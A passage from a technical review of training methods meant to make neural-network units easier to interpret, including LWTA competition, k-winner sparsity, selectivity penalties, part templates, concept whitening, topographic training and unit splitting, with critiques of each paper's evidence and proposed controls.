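When both networks are labelled with SoftWPMI, competition raises the similarity in all 16 cells of the full table, by an average of 0.020 with CLIP and 0.012 with MPNet. The last column uses a version of cosine similarity that cubes the values to give the largest more weight, and there the network trained with competition scores below the ordinary network in 3 of 16 cells. The labels in the bottom row get the highest CLIP similarity in the full table but the lowest MPNet similarity, so whether they count as good depends on the encoder.

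A more basic problem is that a hidden unit has no correct class name. DeiT-Tiny has 768 hidden units in this block, while ImageNet has 1,000 classes, and neither the paper nor its supplement explains how the researchers paired units with classes. They could have chosen the class whose images activate a unit most, for example, or the class whose score the unit raises most, and these choices would test different things.

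The scores suggest that the pairing carried little information. For a ResNet-50's output units, Oikarinen and Weng found that replacing 20,000 common words with the class names raised the MPNet similarity from 0.53 to 0.97, since the list then contained the right answers. In *DISCOVER*, the same replacement hardly changed the MPNet similarity and lowered the CLIP similarity. This could happen if the analysis compared the first hidden unit with the first class, the second with the second, and so on. Neither paper reports the similarity between unrelated class names, which would be a useful baseline. Panousis and Chatzis say their code is public, so it may be possible to check how they did the comparison.

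The consistent increase is also weaker evidence than 16 separate results would be, because all the cells compare the same two networks, which differ in augmentation as well as in competition. CLIP-Dissect's labels can also change for reasons unrelated to competition, such as the number of probe images. In an example from *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, one unit's label changed from "merchandising" to "slogan" to "signage" as the number of probe images grew from 100 to 10,000. Another unit was labelled "python", "sculpture" and "reptiles", then "python" again with 50,000 images.

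### Reading the winners for one image

Panousis and Chatzis also present lists of labels for individual images. For one image, apparently of a white furry animal, these were the labels of the most active units in three versions of DeiT-Tiny:

| Ordinary | Blocks of 8 | Blocks of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| white fur under the tail | white fur under the tail | fluffy white appearance |
| red or orange beak and legs | cucumber plant | large fluffy white dog |
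| white plumage | fox | large fluffy white dog |
| black coat with tan markings | pale grey or cream fur | egret |
| large fluffy white dog | white plumage | white or cream coat |
| reddish-brown fur | white and grey plumage | blue-grey body |
| shaggy grey coat | cabbage-like leaves | white plumage |

The researchers criticise the ordinary network's list for irrelevant entries such as the beak and the reddish-brown fur. The list for blocks of 16 looks better, particularly at the top, although it includes an egret. With blocks of eight, the second-highest entry is a cucumber plant. A few images can't show which network produces more relevant lists on average.

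A unit's label also depends on how CLIP-Dissect scores the match. On another image, the most active unit in the network with blocks of eight was labelled "Belgian Malinois" (a breed of dog) with cosine similarity and "ferret" with SoftWPMI. Another unit was labelled "herd Alpine ibex" with cosine similarity and "black/white stripes" with SoftWPMI. The shorter list makes such labels easier to inspect by hand, but no more reliable.

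### What counts as an active unit

For the image of the white animal, the ordinary DeiT-Tiny had 757 of its 768 units active, compared with 48 for the version with blocks of 16. Across ImageNet's validation images, an average of 98% of the ordinary network's units were active. These counts make the difference in sparsity look larger than it is, because GELU almost never outputs exactly zero.

In theory, GELU is zero only when its input is zero, although rounding can turn a few very small outputs into zeros. Its minimum output is about −0.17, for an input of about −0.75. The six "active" units at the bottom of the ordinary network's list all have this minimum activation of −0.17, so it is misleading to call them active in the same sense as a unit with an activation of 3.

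If the table shows the seven largest activations, as the paper's description suggests, the ordinary network's strong activity is concentrated in even fewer units. Its seventh-highest activation is less than a quarter of its highest (0.71 against 3.06). In the network with blocks of 16, the seventh is about half the highest (5.96 against 11.6). The units that remain active after competition forces most to zero can therefore be more evenly active than the strongest units in an ordinary network.

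ReLU provides a better baseline because its units can be exactly zero without competing. Li, You and colleagues (2022), in *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon*, trained a ViT-Base with ReLU and found that 6.3% of its hidden units were active on average, about the same share as with LWTA blocks of 16. Replacing GELU with ReLU lowered accuracy from 47.78% to 47.58% on ImageNet-21k, a version of ImageNet with about 21,000 classes. The share was higher in the first and last few layers, so someone interpreting the last layer would have more active units to examine than the average suggests. Larger networks also tended to be sparser, so the share may be higher in DeiT-Tiny, which is smaller than ViT-Base.

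Sparsity alone doesn't show that units have clear meanings. When Li and colleagues trained on randomly labelled images, fewer than 10% of the units in each layer were active. The same was true when they trained on images of random pixels, which contain no objects to detect. They suspect that the way training adjusts the weights makes activations sparse, whatever the data.

Competition still has an advantage over ReLU, because it fixes the number of active units for every image and layer. In the last MLP block of DeiT-Tiny, the 48 winners at the class token make up everything that the block's hidden units contribute to the classification in one pass. A person can check that many labels, and competition lowered DeiT-Tiny's accuracy by 1.1 points. A complete prediction averages four random draws, so its list is longer, and would reach 192 units if every group of competing units had a different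 winner in each draw. Each group also has to pass on one response even if none of its units detects anything relevant, so some of the listed units have activations close to zero.

### Choosing the winners across a whole layer

A *k*-winner rule also fixes the number of active units, but all the units in a layer compete to be among them. Li and colleagues added this rule after the activation function of a ViT-Base, keeping the highest 128 of 3,072 activations at each position. Accuracy on ImageNet was 74.83%, compared with 74.85% for the ordinary network. The rule improved accuracy when the data were corrupted. With 40% of the training labels replaced by random ones, it raised accuracy from 59.44% to 62.13%, and with Gaussian noise in the test images, from 39.54% to 42.29%.

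About 4.2% of the units remain active in this network, the same share as in DeiT-Tiny with blocks of 24, which lost 1.7 points. But DeiT-Tiny had only 32 winners at each position, compared with 128 in this network, so this doesn't show that competition across a layer reduces accuracy less than competition within blocks. *Towards the Connection between Activation Sparsity and Flat Minima* (2026) reports that replacing the activation functions in vision transformers also improved sparsity, by about 50% on ImageNet and Places365, with only a minor loss of accuracy.

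A layer called "top-k" can make positions within an activation map compete, rather than units. In *From Local Cues to Global Percepts* (2025), a convolutional layer keeps only the highest values in each map, so every unit can remain active on every image. This might show more clearly where a unit responds, but it doesn't reduce the number of units to interpret.

### Evidence from later networks

A literature search found no independent replication of *DISCOVER*, although one may exist. However, in *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) ran a controlled test of a *k*-winner rule in a small language model trained on children's stories. Each MLP block had 8,192 hidden units, and only the 8 with the highest activations stayed active at each position.

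The evaluation used 100 units sampled from each network. For each unit, a language model wrote a description based on the passages that most activated the unit, then used the description to decide which of 20 new passages activated it. Ten of the 20 did, so guessing would be right half of the time.

| Network | Hidden units per MLP block | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| *k*-winner | 8,192 | 86.6% |
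| Ordinary, same width | 8,192 | 66.7% |
| Ordinary, same loss | 1,024 | 60.5% |

The comparison with the ordinary network of the same width shows that most of the improvement came from sparsity. In the other comparison, the *k*-winner network needed eight times as many hidden units to predict text equally well. Korznikov and colleagues used one random seed for all their networks. Their test may also favour units that are rarely active, because a broad description can easily separate a few distinctive passages from ordinary ones. Even so, the 20-point difference between networks of equal width is far larger than any difference in *DISCOVER*.

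Other language models gave similar results. *TopK Language Models* (2025) reports more specialised units with a moderate increase in model size, and *Self-Ablating Transformers* (2025) uses extra gating weights to apply a *k*-winner rule to attention units as well. It is unclear how far these results apply to vision. Korznikov and colleagues kept only 0.1% of units active, whereas the sparsest network in *DISCOVER* kept 4.2%, and a photograph may need more active units than a word in a children's story.

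*ConwayNet* (2026) shows why an apparent gain in interpretability needs a control. It uses a different kind of competition in an image network, where units suppress their neighbours, which biologists call lateral inhibition. The researchers made saliency maps, which mark the pixels to which the output is most sensitive. In a convolutional network with inhibition, saliency per pixel was 4 to 14 times higher on the object than off it. However, even untrained networks favoured the object, and the researchers caution that part of the pattern comes from the inhibition itself and that the maps don't show what the network relies on. In a larger type of network, the effect was weak on one dataset, and the researchers couldn't score it on another.

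### An experiment that could settle the question

The deciding comparison is between three versions of one vision transformer, one with GELU, one with LWTA blocks and one with a *k*-winner rule that applies across the whole layer and is as sparse as the LWTA blocks. Researchers should add a ReLU version, train all four with the same augmentation and several random seeds, and score the labels by their correlation with activations on held-out photographs.

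Two controls would help explain an improvement in the labels. The first would add LWTA blocks to the trained GELU network without retraining it. If its labels improved as much as those of a network trained with competition, setting the losers to zero would be enough to produce the improvement, and the units would not have learned to specialise. The second would label the LWTA units twice, once from their outputs and once from their responses before competition. If training had made the units more specialised, their responses before competition should also be easier to label than those of units in an ordinary network.

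Detecting small effects requires a large enough sample of units. With 100 units per network, the 95% confidence interval in Korznikov and colleagues' test extended about 5 points either way. Testing all 768 hidden units in DeiT-Tiny's last block would reduce this to less than 2 points for a given network, if the units varied by a similar amount. Differences between training runs would add uncertainty, so each version needs several seeds.

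A test that doesn't depend on the labels would also be useful. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) gives GPT-5.4 the 20 images that most activate a unit and has it predict which of ten new images will activate it. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) instead collected over 15,000 responses from people, who judged where features of six vision transformers were active and what they represented. The results were unrelated to the networks' performance on other tasks, so a competitive network's accuracy doesn't indicate how readable its units are.

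The monosemanticity score from *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* matched people's choices in 79% of cases, but it needs adjusting for LWTA units. The score rescales each unit's activations from the lowest to the highest, and an LWTA winner can have a negative activation. If a unit's activations range from −8 to 12, its output of 0 on images where it loses is rescaled to 0.4, so it would count as moderately active on those images. Measuring each unit only on the images where it wins would avoid this, provided the researchers also report how often it wins.

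## Other ways to train units that are easier to label

Competition limits how many units can be active together, but not what each one responds to. Other training methods influence what a unit responds to more directly, usually by adding a term to the loss. They may push a unit to respond to one class, one part of an object, a concept the researcher has chosen, or much the same things as its neighbours.

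### Three goals that are easy to confuse

Papers on interpretable training often conflate three properties of a unit. A unit is selective for a class if it activates much more strongly on that class than on others. It matches a concept if the concept's presence predicts the unit's activation. It is easy to understand if people who have seen some examples can predict its response to new images, as in Zimmermann and colleagues' experiments.

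A unit can have one of these properties without the others. A unit that is active only on photographs from the class "airplane" may still be responding to blue sky. A unit that responds to snow matches a concept but isn't specific to one class of scene. People may find it easy to predict when a unit for an unusual curve will be active, even though no list of concepts contains a word for that curve.

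The selectivity index, which compares a unit's mean activation on its top class with its mean on all the others, doesn't reliably distinguish a unit with one meaning from a unit with two. Suppose there are 200 classes, and a unit's mean activation is 3 on the classes it responds to and 0.1 on the rest. If it responds only to beagles, its index is 0.94. If it responds to beagles and school buses, the index is 0.93, and with ten unrelated classes it is still 0.86.

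### Penalising and rewarding class selectivity

In *Selectivity considered harmful*, Leavitt and Morcos trained networks with the loss

loss = cross-entropy − α × mean selectivity.

They averaged the index over the units in each convolutional layer and then over the layers, so that wide layers didn't dominate the mean. A negative α penalises selectivity, and a positive α rewards it. With a cross-entropy of 2, a mean selectivity of 0.35 and α = −1, the loss is 2.35, and training can lower it by making units less selective.

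Reducing selectivity improved a ResNet-18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet. With α = −1, mean selectivity fell from 0.35 to 0.22, and accuracy rose from 51.6% to 53.6%. With α = −3, selectivity was 0.12 and accuracy was about the same as without the penalty. Accuracy fell below that level only when selectivity was below about 0.10. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-20 lost no accuracy when its selectivity fell by a factor of 2.5, and lost about 2 percentage points when it fell by a factor of 20.

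Rewarding selectivity had the opposite effect. The ResNet-18's accuracy fell even at the smallest weight tested, 0.1, and was down to about 25% at α = 5. Most units were still active on at least 80% of images at α = 0.7, when accuracy had already fallen significantly, so the initial loss does not seem to come from units becoming selective by being inactive on almost every image.

The penalty could also move class information from single units to directions, which are weighted combinations of units. Leavitt and Morcos therefore searched each layer for the direction with the highest selectivity. In all but the last two convolutional layers, this maximum fell as the penalty grew, so the penalty had reduced selectivity along directions as well as in single units. In the last two, where researchers often label units, the maximum hardly changed. A penalised network may therefore still represent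 classes in these layers along directions that can't be found by examining single units.

These results show that the networks learned more class selectivity than they needed. They leave open whether readable units reduce accuracy, because a unit can be readable without being selective for a class. A network with less class selectivity might even have more units that respond to parts shared by many classes. Labelling the units of the penalised networks would test this.

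Some researchers deliberately suppress monosemantic units, and Kowalska and Kwaśnicka describe the question of whether to encourage or inhibit them as unsettled. Wang, Di and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Towards Emergence*, start from the observation that larger language models seem to have fewer such units, and suspect that this helps performance. During pretraining, they inhibit activations with a high value of

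φ = (*a* − *ā*)² / *S*²,

where *ā* is the unit's mean activation and *S*² is the variance. An activation three standard deviations from the mean scores 9. Wang and colleagues report that the method was effective in language models with up to 2.8 billion weights. An earlier version fine-tuned smaller models, including a vision transformer. However, φ measures how unusual an activation is rather than what it means, so a unit that responds strongly but rarely to both dogs and buses can score as high as a unit for dogs alone.

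### One part of an object per unit

In an ordinary network, one unit may respond to both the head and the legs of a cat. In *Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks*, Zhang, Wu and Zhu (2017) tried to restrict each unit in the last convolutional layers to a single part, without using labels for the parts.

Their method first masks the activation map. It finds the position with the highest activation and multiplies the map by a template centred there. If the map has *n* by *n* positions, the template's value at *d* horizontal and vertical steps from the centre is

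*t* = τ max(1 − 4*d*/*n*, −1),

where τ is a small positive constant. The network then sets negative results to zero. On a map of 12 by 12, the template equals τ at the peak, 2τ/3 one step away, τ/3 two steps away and 0 three steps away, so only activity close to the peak remains.

The method also adds a loss for each unit. It assigns the unit to the category whose images activate it most. On those images, the map should fit one of the *n*² templates, one for each possible peak. On all other images, it should fit a negative template with the value −τ everywhere, which an inactive unit fits best. The loss is the negative mutual information between the maps **x** and the templates *T*:

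loss = −Σ *p*(*T*) Σ *p*(**x** | *T*) ln[*p*(**x** | *T*) / *p*(**x**)],

where the outer sum runs over templates and the inner one over maps. The probability *p*(**x** | *T*) increases with the overlap between map and template. The loss is lowest when each map clearly fits one template, so it favours units that are active in one place and on one category. It also assumes that a shape appearing in several places is merely a texture, so the left and right eye may need separate units.

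Zhang and colleagues tested the method on AlexNet and three VGG networks using photographs of animals. They used the same 0.5% threshold as Network Dissection, but counted a unit as matching an annotated part in an individual image only if the IoU was above 0.2. A unit's score was the share of images in which it matched the part it matched most often. In networks trained to recognise one kind of animal, the method raised the average score from 0.35 to 0.65 for AlexNet and from 0.50 to 0.77 for VGG-16.

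The mask may account for some of this improvement. The researchers scored the maps after masking, and a compact active region is more likely to overlap well with a head than a scattered one. Masking an ordinary network without retraining it would show how much the loss adds beyond the mask. The annotated parts were broad, such as head, torso and legs, and the modified networks mostly learned heads, so a high average score can come from many units with the same label.

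The effect on accuracy depended on the task. In networks that recognised one kind of animal, accuracy fell in all 12 comparisons, by 0.2 to 3.3 points. In networks that distinguished several kinds, it rose in all eight, by 0.5 to 8.0 points. Zhang and colleagues suggest that clearer units early in training made later learning easier. But the modified networks also had an extra convolutional layer, which may explain the gain. They didn't test residual networks, because skip connections tend to mix the patterns of different units in one map. A later paper, *Interpretable CNNs for Object Classification* (2019), presents the approach as a general-purpose layer.

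### One class per unit

*Training Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks by Differentiating Class-specific Filters* (Liang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) assigns the units of the last convolutional layer to classes during training. A matrix of gates, **G**, has a row for each class and a column for each unit, with values between 0 (closed) and 1 (open). When the network uses the gates on a training image of a dog, it multiplies each unit's activation map by that unit's gate value for "dog".

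The full loss is

loss = CE + λ₁ CE(gated) + λ₂ *d*(‖**G**‖₁, *g*).

CE is the usual cross-entropy, and CE(gated) is the cross-entropy when activations pass through the gates. ‖**G**‖₁ is the sum of all gate values, and *d* penalises this sum only when it exceeds a limit, *g*. Each unit's highest gate value stays at 1, so every unit is open for at least one class. If a unit's gate for dogs is closed, the unit can't help recognise dogs in the gated version, so training has to rely on units whose gates for dogs are open.

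Using both paths at once trained the class-specific units poorly, because the gradients through the mostly closed gates were weak. Liang and colleagues therefore alternated between the paths, using the gates in one of every three epochs on CIFAR-10. The trained network classifies new images without the gates, since the correct class is unknown.

On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-20 reached 91.9% accuracy with this method and 91.7% without it. On ImageNet, a ResNet-18 reached 67.8% with it and 69.8% without it. Liang and colleagues call the results comparable, but the 1.9-point loss on ImageNet is larger than the loss from LWTA blocks of 16 in DeiT-Tiny.

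To measure how specific the units were, they calculated the mutual information between each unit's activation and each class, then averaged the highest value for each unit. On CIFAR-10, this score rose from 0.112 to 0.160. The ImageNet scores, 0.551 without gates and 0.626 with them, are too high for this definition. Mutual information can't exceed the entropy of class membership, which is only about 0.008 nats for one class in 1,000, so the researchers must have calculated these scores differently.

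ImageNet is also difficult because the layer has 512 units for 1,000 classes. The average gate value was 0.0016, which gives each class a total of about 0.8 across all units, less than one fully open gate. Many classes therefore shared units or had only partly open gates. The method seems better suited to problems with few classes.

The gates made individual classes depend on particular units. When Liang and colleagues removed the units whose gate value for "plane" was above 0.5, the CIFAR-10 network could no longer recognise planes. An ordinary network could still recognise planes after losing the 10% of its units most active on them. But someone labelling a plane unit would still have to find out whether it responds to wings, sky or something else that distinguishes planes from the other nine classes.

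It isn't clear why increasing class specificity did so little harm here when it did so much in Leavitt and Morcos's experiments. The reason may be that the gates restrict units only in the gated path, so a unit in the ordinary path can respond to several classes without any direct penalty. Liang and colleagues also changed only one layer, but this is a less likely explanation because Leavitt and Morcos obtained similar results even when they applied their term to only the last three layers.

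### Concept whitening

Whitening makes the units of a layer uncorrelated. Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020), in *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, combine it with a rotation that assigns chosen concepts to particular units, which they call axes. Their method replaces one batch normalization layer, which can leave units correlated.

The first step subtracts the mean activations **μ** from the layer's activations **z** and multiplies the result by a matrix **W**:

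**z**′ = **W**(**z** − **μ**), with **W**ᵀ**W** = **Σ**⁻¹,

where **Σ** is the matrix of variances and covariances. Each unit then has a variance of 1 and no correlation with the others.

Rotating whitened activations leaves them whitened, so the rotation can be chosen to suit the concepts. For *k* concepts, the second step looks for perpendicular axes **q**₁ to **q**ₖ that maximise

Σⱼ **q**ⱼ · **m**ⱼ,

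where **m**ⱼ is the average of **z**′ over the example images of concept *j*. Suppose the airplane images average (0.6, 0.8) on two whitened units. An axis pointing in this direction raises their average from 0.6 on the first unit to 1. With several concepts, the axes may have to compromise, because they must stay at right angles.

The network trains on classification as usual, and the method adjusts the rotation after every 20 batches. Each concept needs its own set of example images, but the images for the main task need no concept labels. Chen and colleagues made their examples by cropping objects from photographs in MS COCO, where annotators have marked 80 kinds of object.

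They started from networks already trained on Places365, replaced one layer and trained for one more epoch. The table shows accuracy averaged over five runs with three random concepts each.

| Network | Original | With concept whitening |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 with batch normalization | 53.6% | 53.3% |
| ResNet-18 | 54.5% | 53.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 54.7% | 54.9% |
| DenseNet-161 | 55.3% | 55.5% |

The differences are small, although the extra epoch may have helped if the original networks didn't get one too.

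The researchers used the AUC to measure how well each axis separated new images of its concept from images of the other 79 concepts. The axes generally did better than the best single unit of an ordinary network and directions fitted to a finished network. This is good evidence that an axis matches its concept, but weaker evidence that the axis is easy to read in normal use, because the test images were also cropped to the object.

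In early layers, an axis's assigned name can be misleading. When Chen and colleagues whitened the second layer of a ResNet-18, the images that most activated the "airplane" axis mostly showed white or grey objects on a blue background. In the sixteenth layer, they showed airplanes. Researchers therefore still have to check an axis's label, even when the network was trained to match the axis to that label.

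The method also gives meanings to only a few axes. Chen and colleagues trained three or seven concepts at a time, in layers with up to hundreds of units. The objective doesn't make the remaining axes readable, and mixing the old units could destroy meanings that some of them had, as random rotation did in Bau and colleagues' experiment. Another problem is that whitening forces axes to be uncorrelated even when their concepts often occur together, as airplanes and sky do. Chen and colleagues suggest allowing correlation within groups of related axes.

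When a concept's axis is known, it is easy to test whether the network uses the concept. The researchers shuffled an axis's values between images and divided the resulting loss by the original one. Shuffling the "airplane" axis clearly increased the loss for the class "airfield", but the ratio stayed near 1 for "bedroom". They applied the same procedure to skin lesions, with "age under 20" and "size at least 10 mm" as concepts. Since a photograph doesn't show the patient's age directly, the age axis can represent only visible features correlated with age.

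### Topographic training

Topographic training arranges units on a grid and makes neighbours alike, much as nearby cells in the visual cortex tend to respond to similar things. Ranka, Pandere and D'souza (2026), in *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity*, tested whether this also makes a vision transformer easier to interpret. They used the loss

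loss = cross-entropy + α Σ ‖**w**ᵢ − **w**ⱼ‖²,

where the sum runs over pairs of neighbouring units and **w**ᵢ contains the incoming weights of unit *i*. Two neighbours with weights (1, 2) and (1, 0) add 4α, and identical neighbours add nothing.

They trained ViT-S on ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes, and applied the penalty to the output of every attention block. Each output has 384 units, arranged in a 16-by-24 grid. The table shows averages over three networks per setting.

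| Weight α | Accuracy | Unit monosemanticity | Patching ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61.2% | 0.234 | 1.68 |
| 0.1 | 61.4% | 0.235 | 2.27 |
| 1 | 59.6% | 0.236 | 2.79 |

The monosemanticity measure is 1 − *H*/*H*max, where *H* is the entropy of a unit's activation across the classes and *H*max is the highest possible entropy. It equals 1 if only one class activates the unit. Topographic training had no significant effect on this measure. As Ranka and colleagues acknowledge, the measure is limited because, like the selectivity index, it only captures selectivity for classes. A unit that responds to stripes would score low even if its meaning were obvious. The units also had no non-linearity of their own, so they were less likely to have individual meanings.

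The patching ratio measures how much a group of units affects the output. For each of 20 classes, the researchers took the 16 units that the class activated most. They copied these units' activations from an image of the class into the network as it processed another image, and measured how much the output changed. The ratio is this change divided by the change from copying 16 random units. A ratio of 2.79 means that the selected units changed the output almost three times as much as random ones.

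Ranka and colleagues conclude that topographic training concentrates the network's computation in local clusters of units. The evidence for clusters is weak, because they chose the units by activation, not position. With α = 1, the selected units were only 6% closer together on the grid than in the ordinary network. With α = 0.1, they were not significantly closer, yet the ratio had already risen from 1.68 to 2.27. Something other than closeness must explain at least that part of the increase.

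The statistical evidence is also uncertain. Treating the 20 classes in three networks as 60 separate results gives *p* < 0.0001, but results from the same network aren't independent. Comparing the averages for each training run gives *p* = 0.082, with only three runs per setting. In a smaller, four-layer transformer, the ratio never exceeded 1.42.

Ranka and colleagues also trained sparse autoencoders on the sixth block. They report that the average number of active directions fell from 1,274 to 1,134, and interpret this as a sign of less superposition. But they describe an autoencoder that keeps only 32 directions active, which contradicts both numbers. Even if the counts are right, differences in accuracy between the networks could explain much of the decrease, as they concede.

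### Comparing the costs

The accuracy changes in the table are in percentage points, relative to each paper's own baseline. "Extra labels" means labels beyond those needed for ordinary classification.

| Training method | Extra labels | Change in accuracy | How the paper measured units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less class selectivity | None | +2.0 at best (ResNet-18) | Selectivity index |
| More class selectivity | None | About −27 at α = 5 (ResNet-18) | Selectivity index |
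| One object part per unit | None for training | −3.3 to −0.2 with one category, +0.5 to +8.0 with several | Overlap with annotated parts, stability of location |
| One class per unit | None | −1.9 on ImageNet, +0.2 on CIFAR-10 | Mutual information with classes |
| Concept whitening | Example images for each concept | −0.6 to +0.2 | AUC on images of each concept |
| Topographic training | None | +0.2 at α = 0.1, −1.6 at α = 1 | Entropy across classes, patching ratio |

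The accuracy figures can't be used to rank the methods, because the networks, datasets and training schedules differ. The methods also differ in scope, since concept whitening changes one layer for a few concepts while the selectivity terms affect every convolutional layer.

The measures of readability are even harder to compare. In most of these experiments, the researchers measured roughly the property they had trained for, such as a match with object parts or classes. None of the main experiments tested whether people could predict a unit's response to new photographs. Concept whitening has the best evidence of a match with named concepts, but only for concepts chosen in advance.

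### Splitting units without retraining

A researcher who can't accept any change in accuracy can divide the units of a trained network into simpler ones. *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) does this without changing the network's output. For a given unit, the method collects the image positions that activate it most and records how much each unit in the previous layer contributed to the activation. It then groups positions with similar contributions. If dogs and violins activate the unit through different earlier units, their positions form separate groups.

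The method creates a subunit for each group and divides the original unit's weights between them. A weight that clearly matters more to one group goes to that group's subunit, and the subunits share the others equally. For example, a unit might have weights of 2, 3 and 1 on earlier units that detect fur, strings and brown surfaces. The dog subunit gets weights of 2, 0 and 0.5, and the violin subunit gets 0, 3 and 0.5. If an image of a brown dog gives inputs of 1, 0 and 1, the subunits output 2.5 and 0.5, which add up to the original unit's output of 3.

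Bağcı and colleagues tested the method on several models, including DINOv2, and report that the subunits were at least competitive with sparse autoencoders in monosemanticity. The subunits leave no reconstruction error, and the method needs no labels. But it finds the groups only from strong activations, so the subunits may not explain weaker ones. Splitting the unit can show whether a dog or a violin activated it, but the next layer still receives only the sum.

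*Emergent Hierarchical Monosemantic Neurons from the Group-Contrastive Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2026) describes a module trained on the representations of an already trained image-text model. Forward-forward training gives each layer its own objective instead of sending errors backwards through the network. According to the paper, the module's units became monosemantic without any pressure to be sparse. Units in the first layers responded to concrete objects, later ones to objects with related functions, and the last ones to properties of the surroundings. Labels for these units describe only the added module, so a researcher would still need to show that the original model uses the same information to produce its output.
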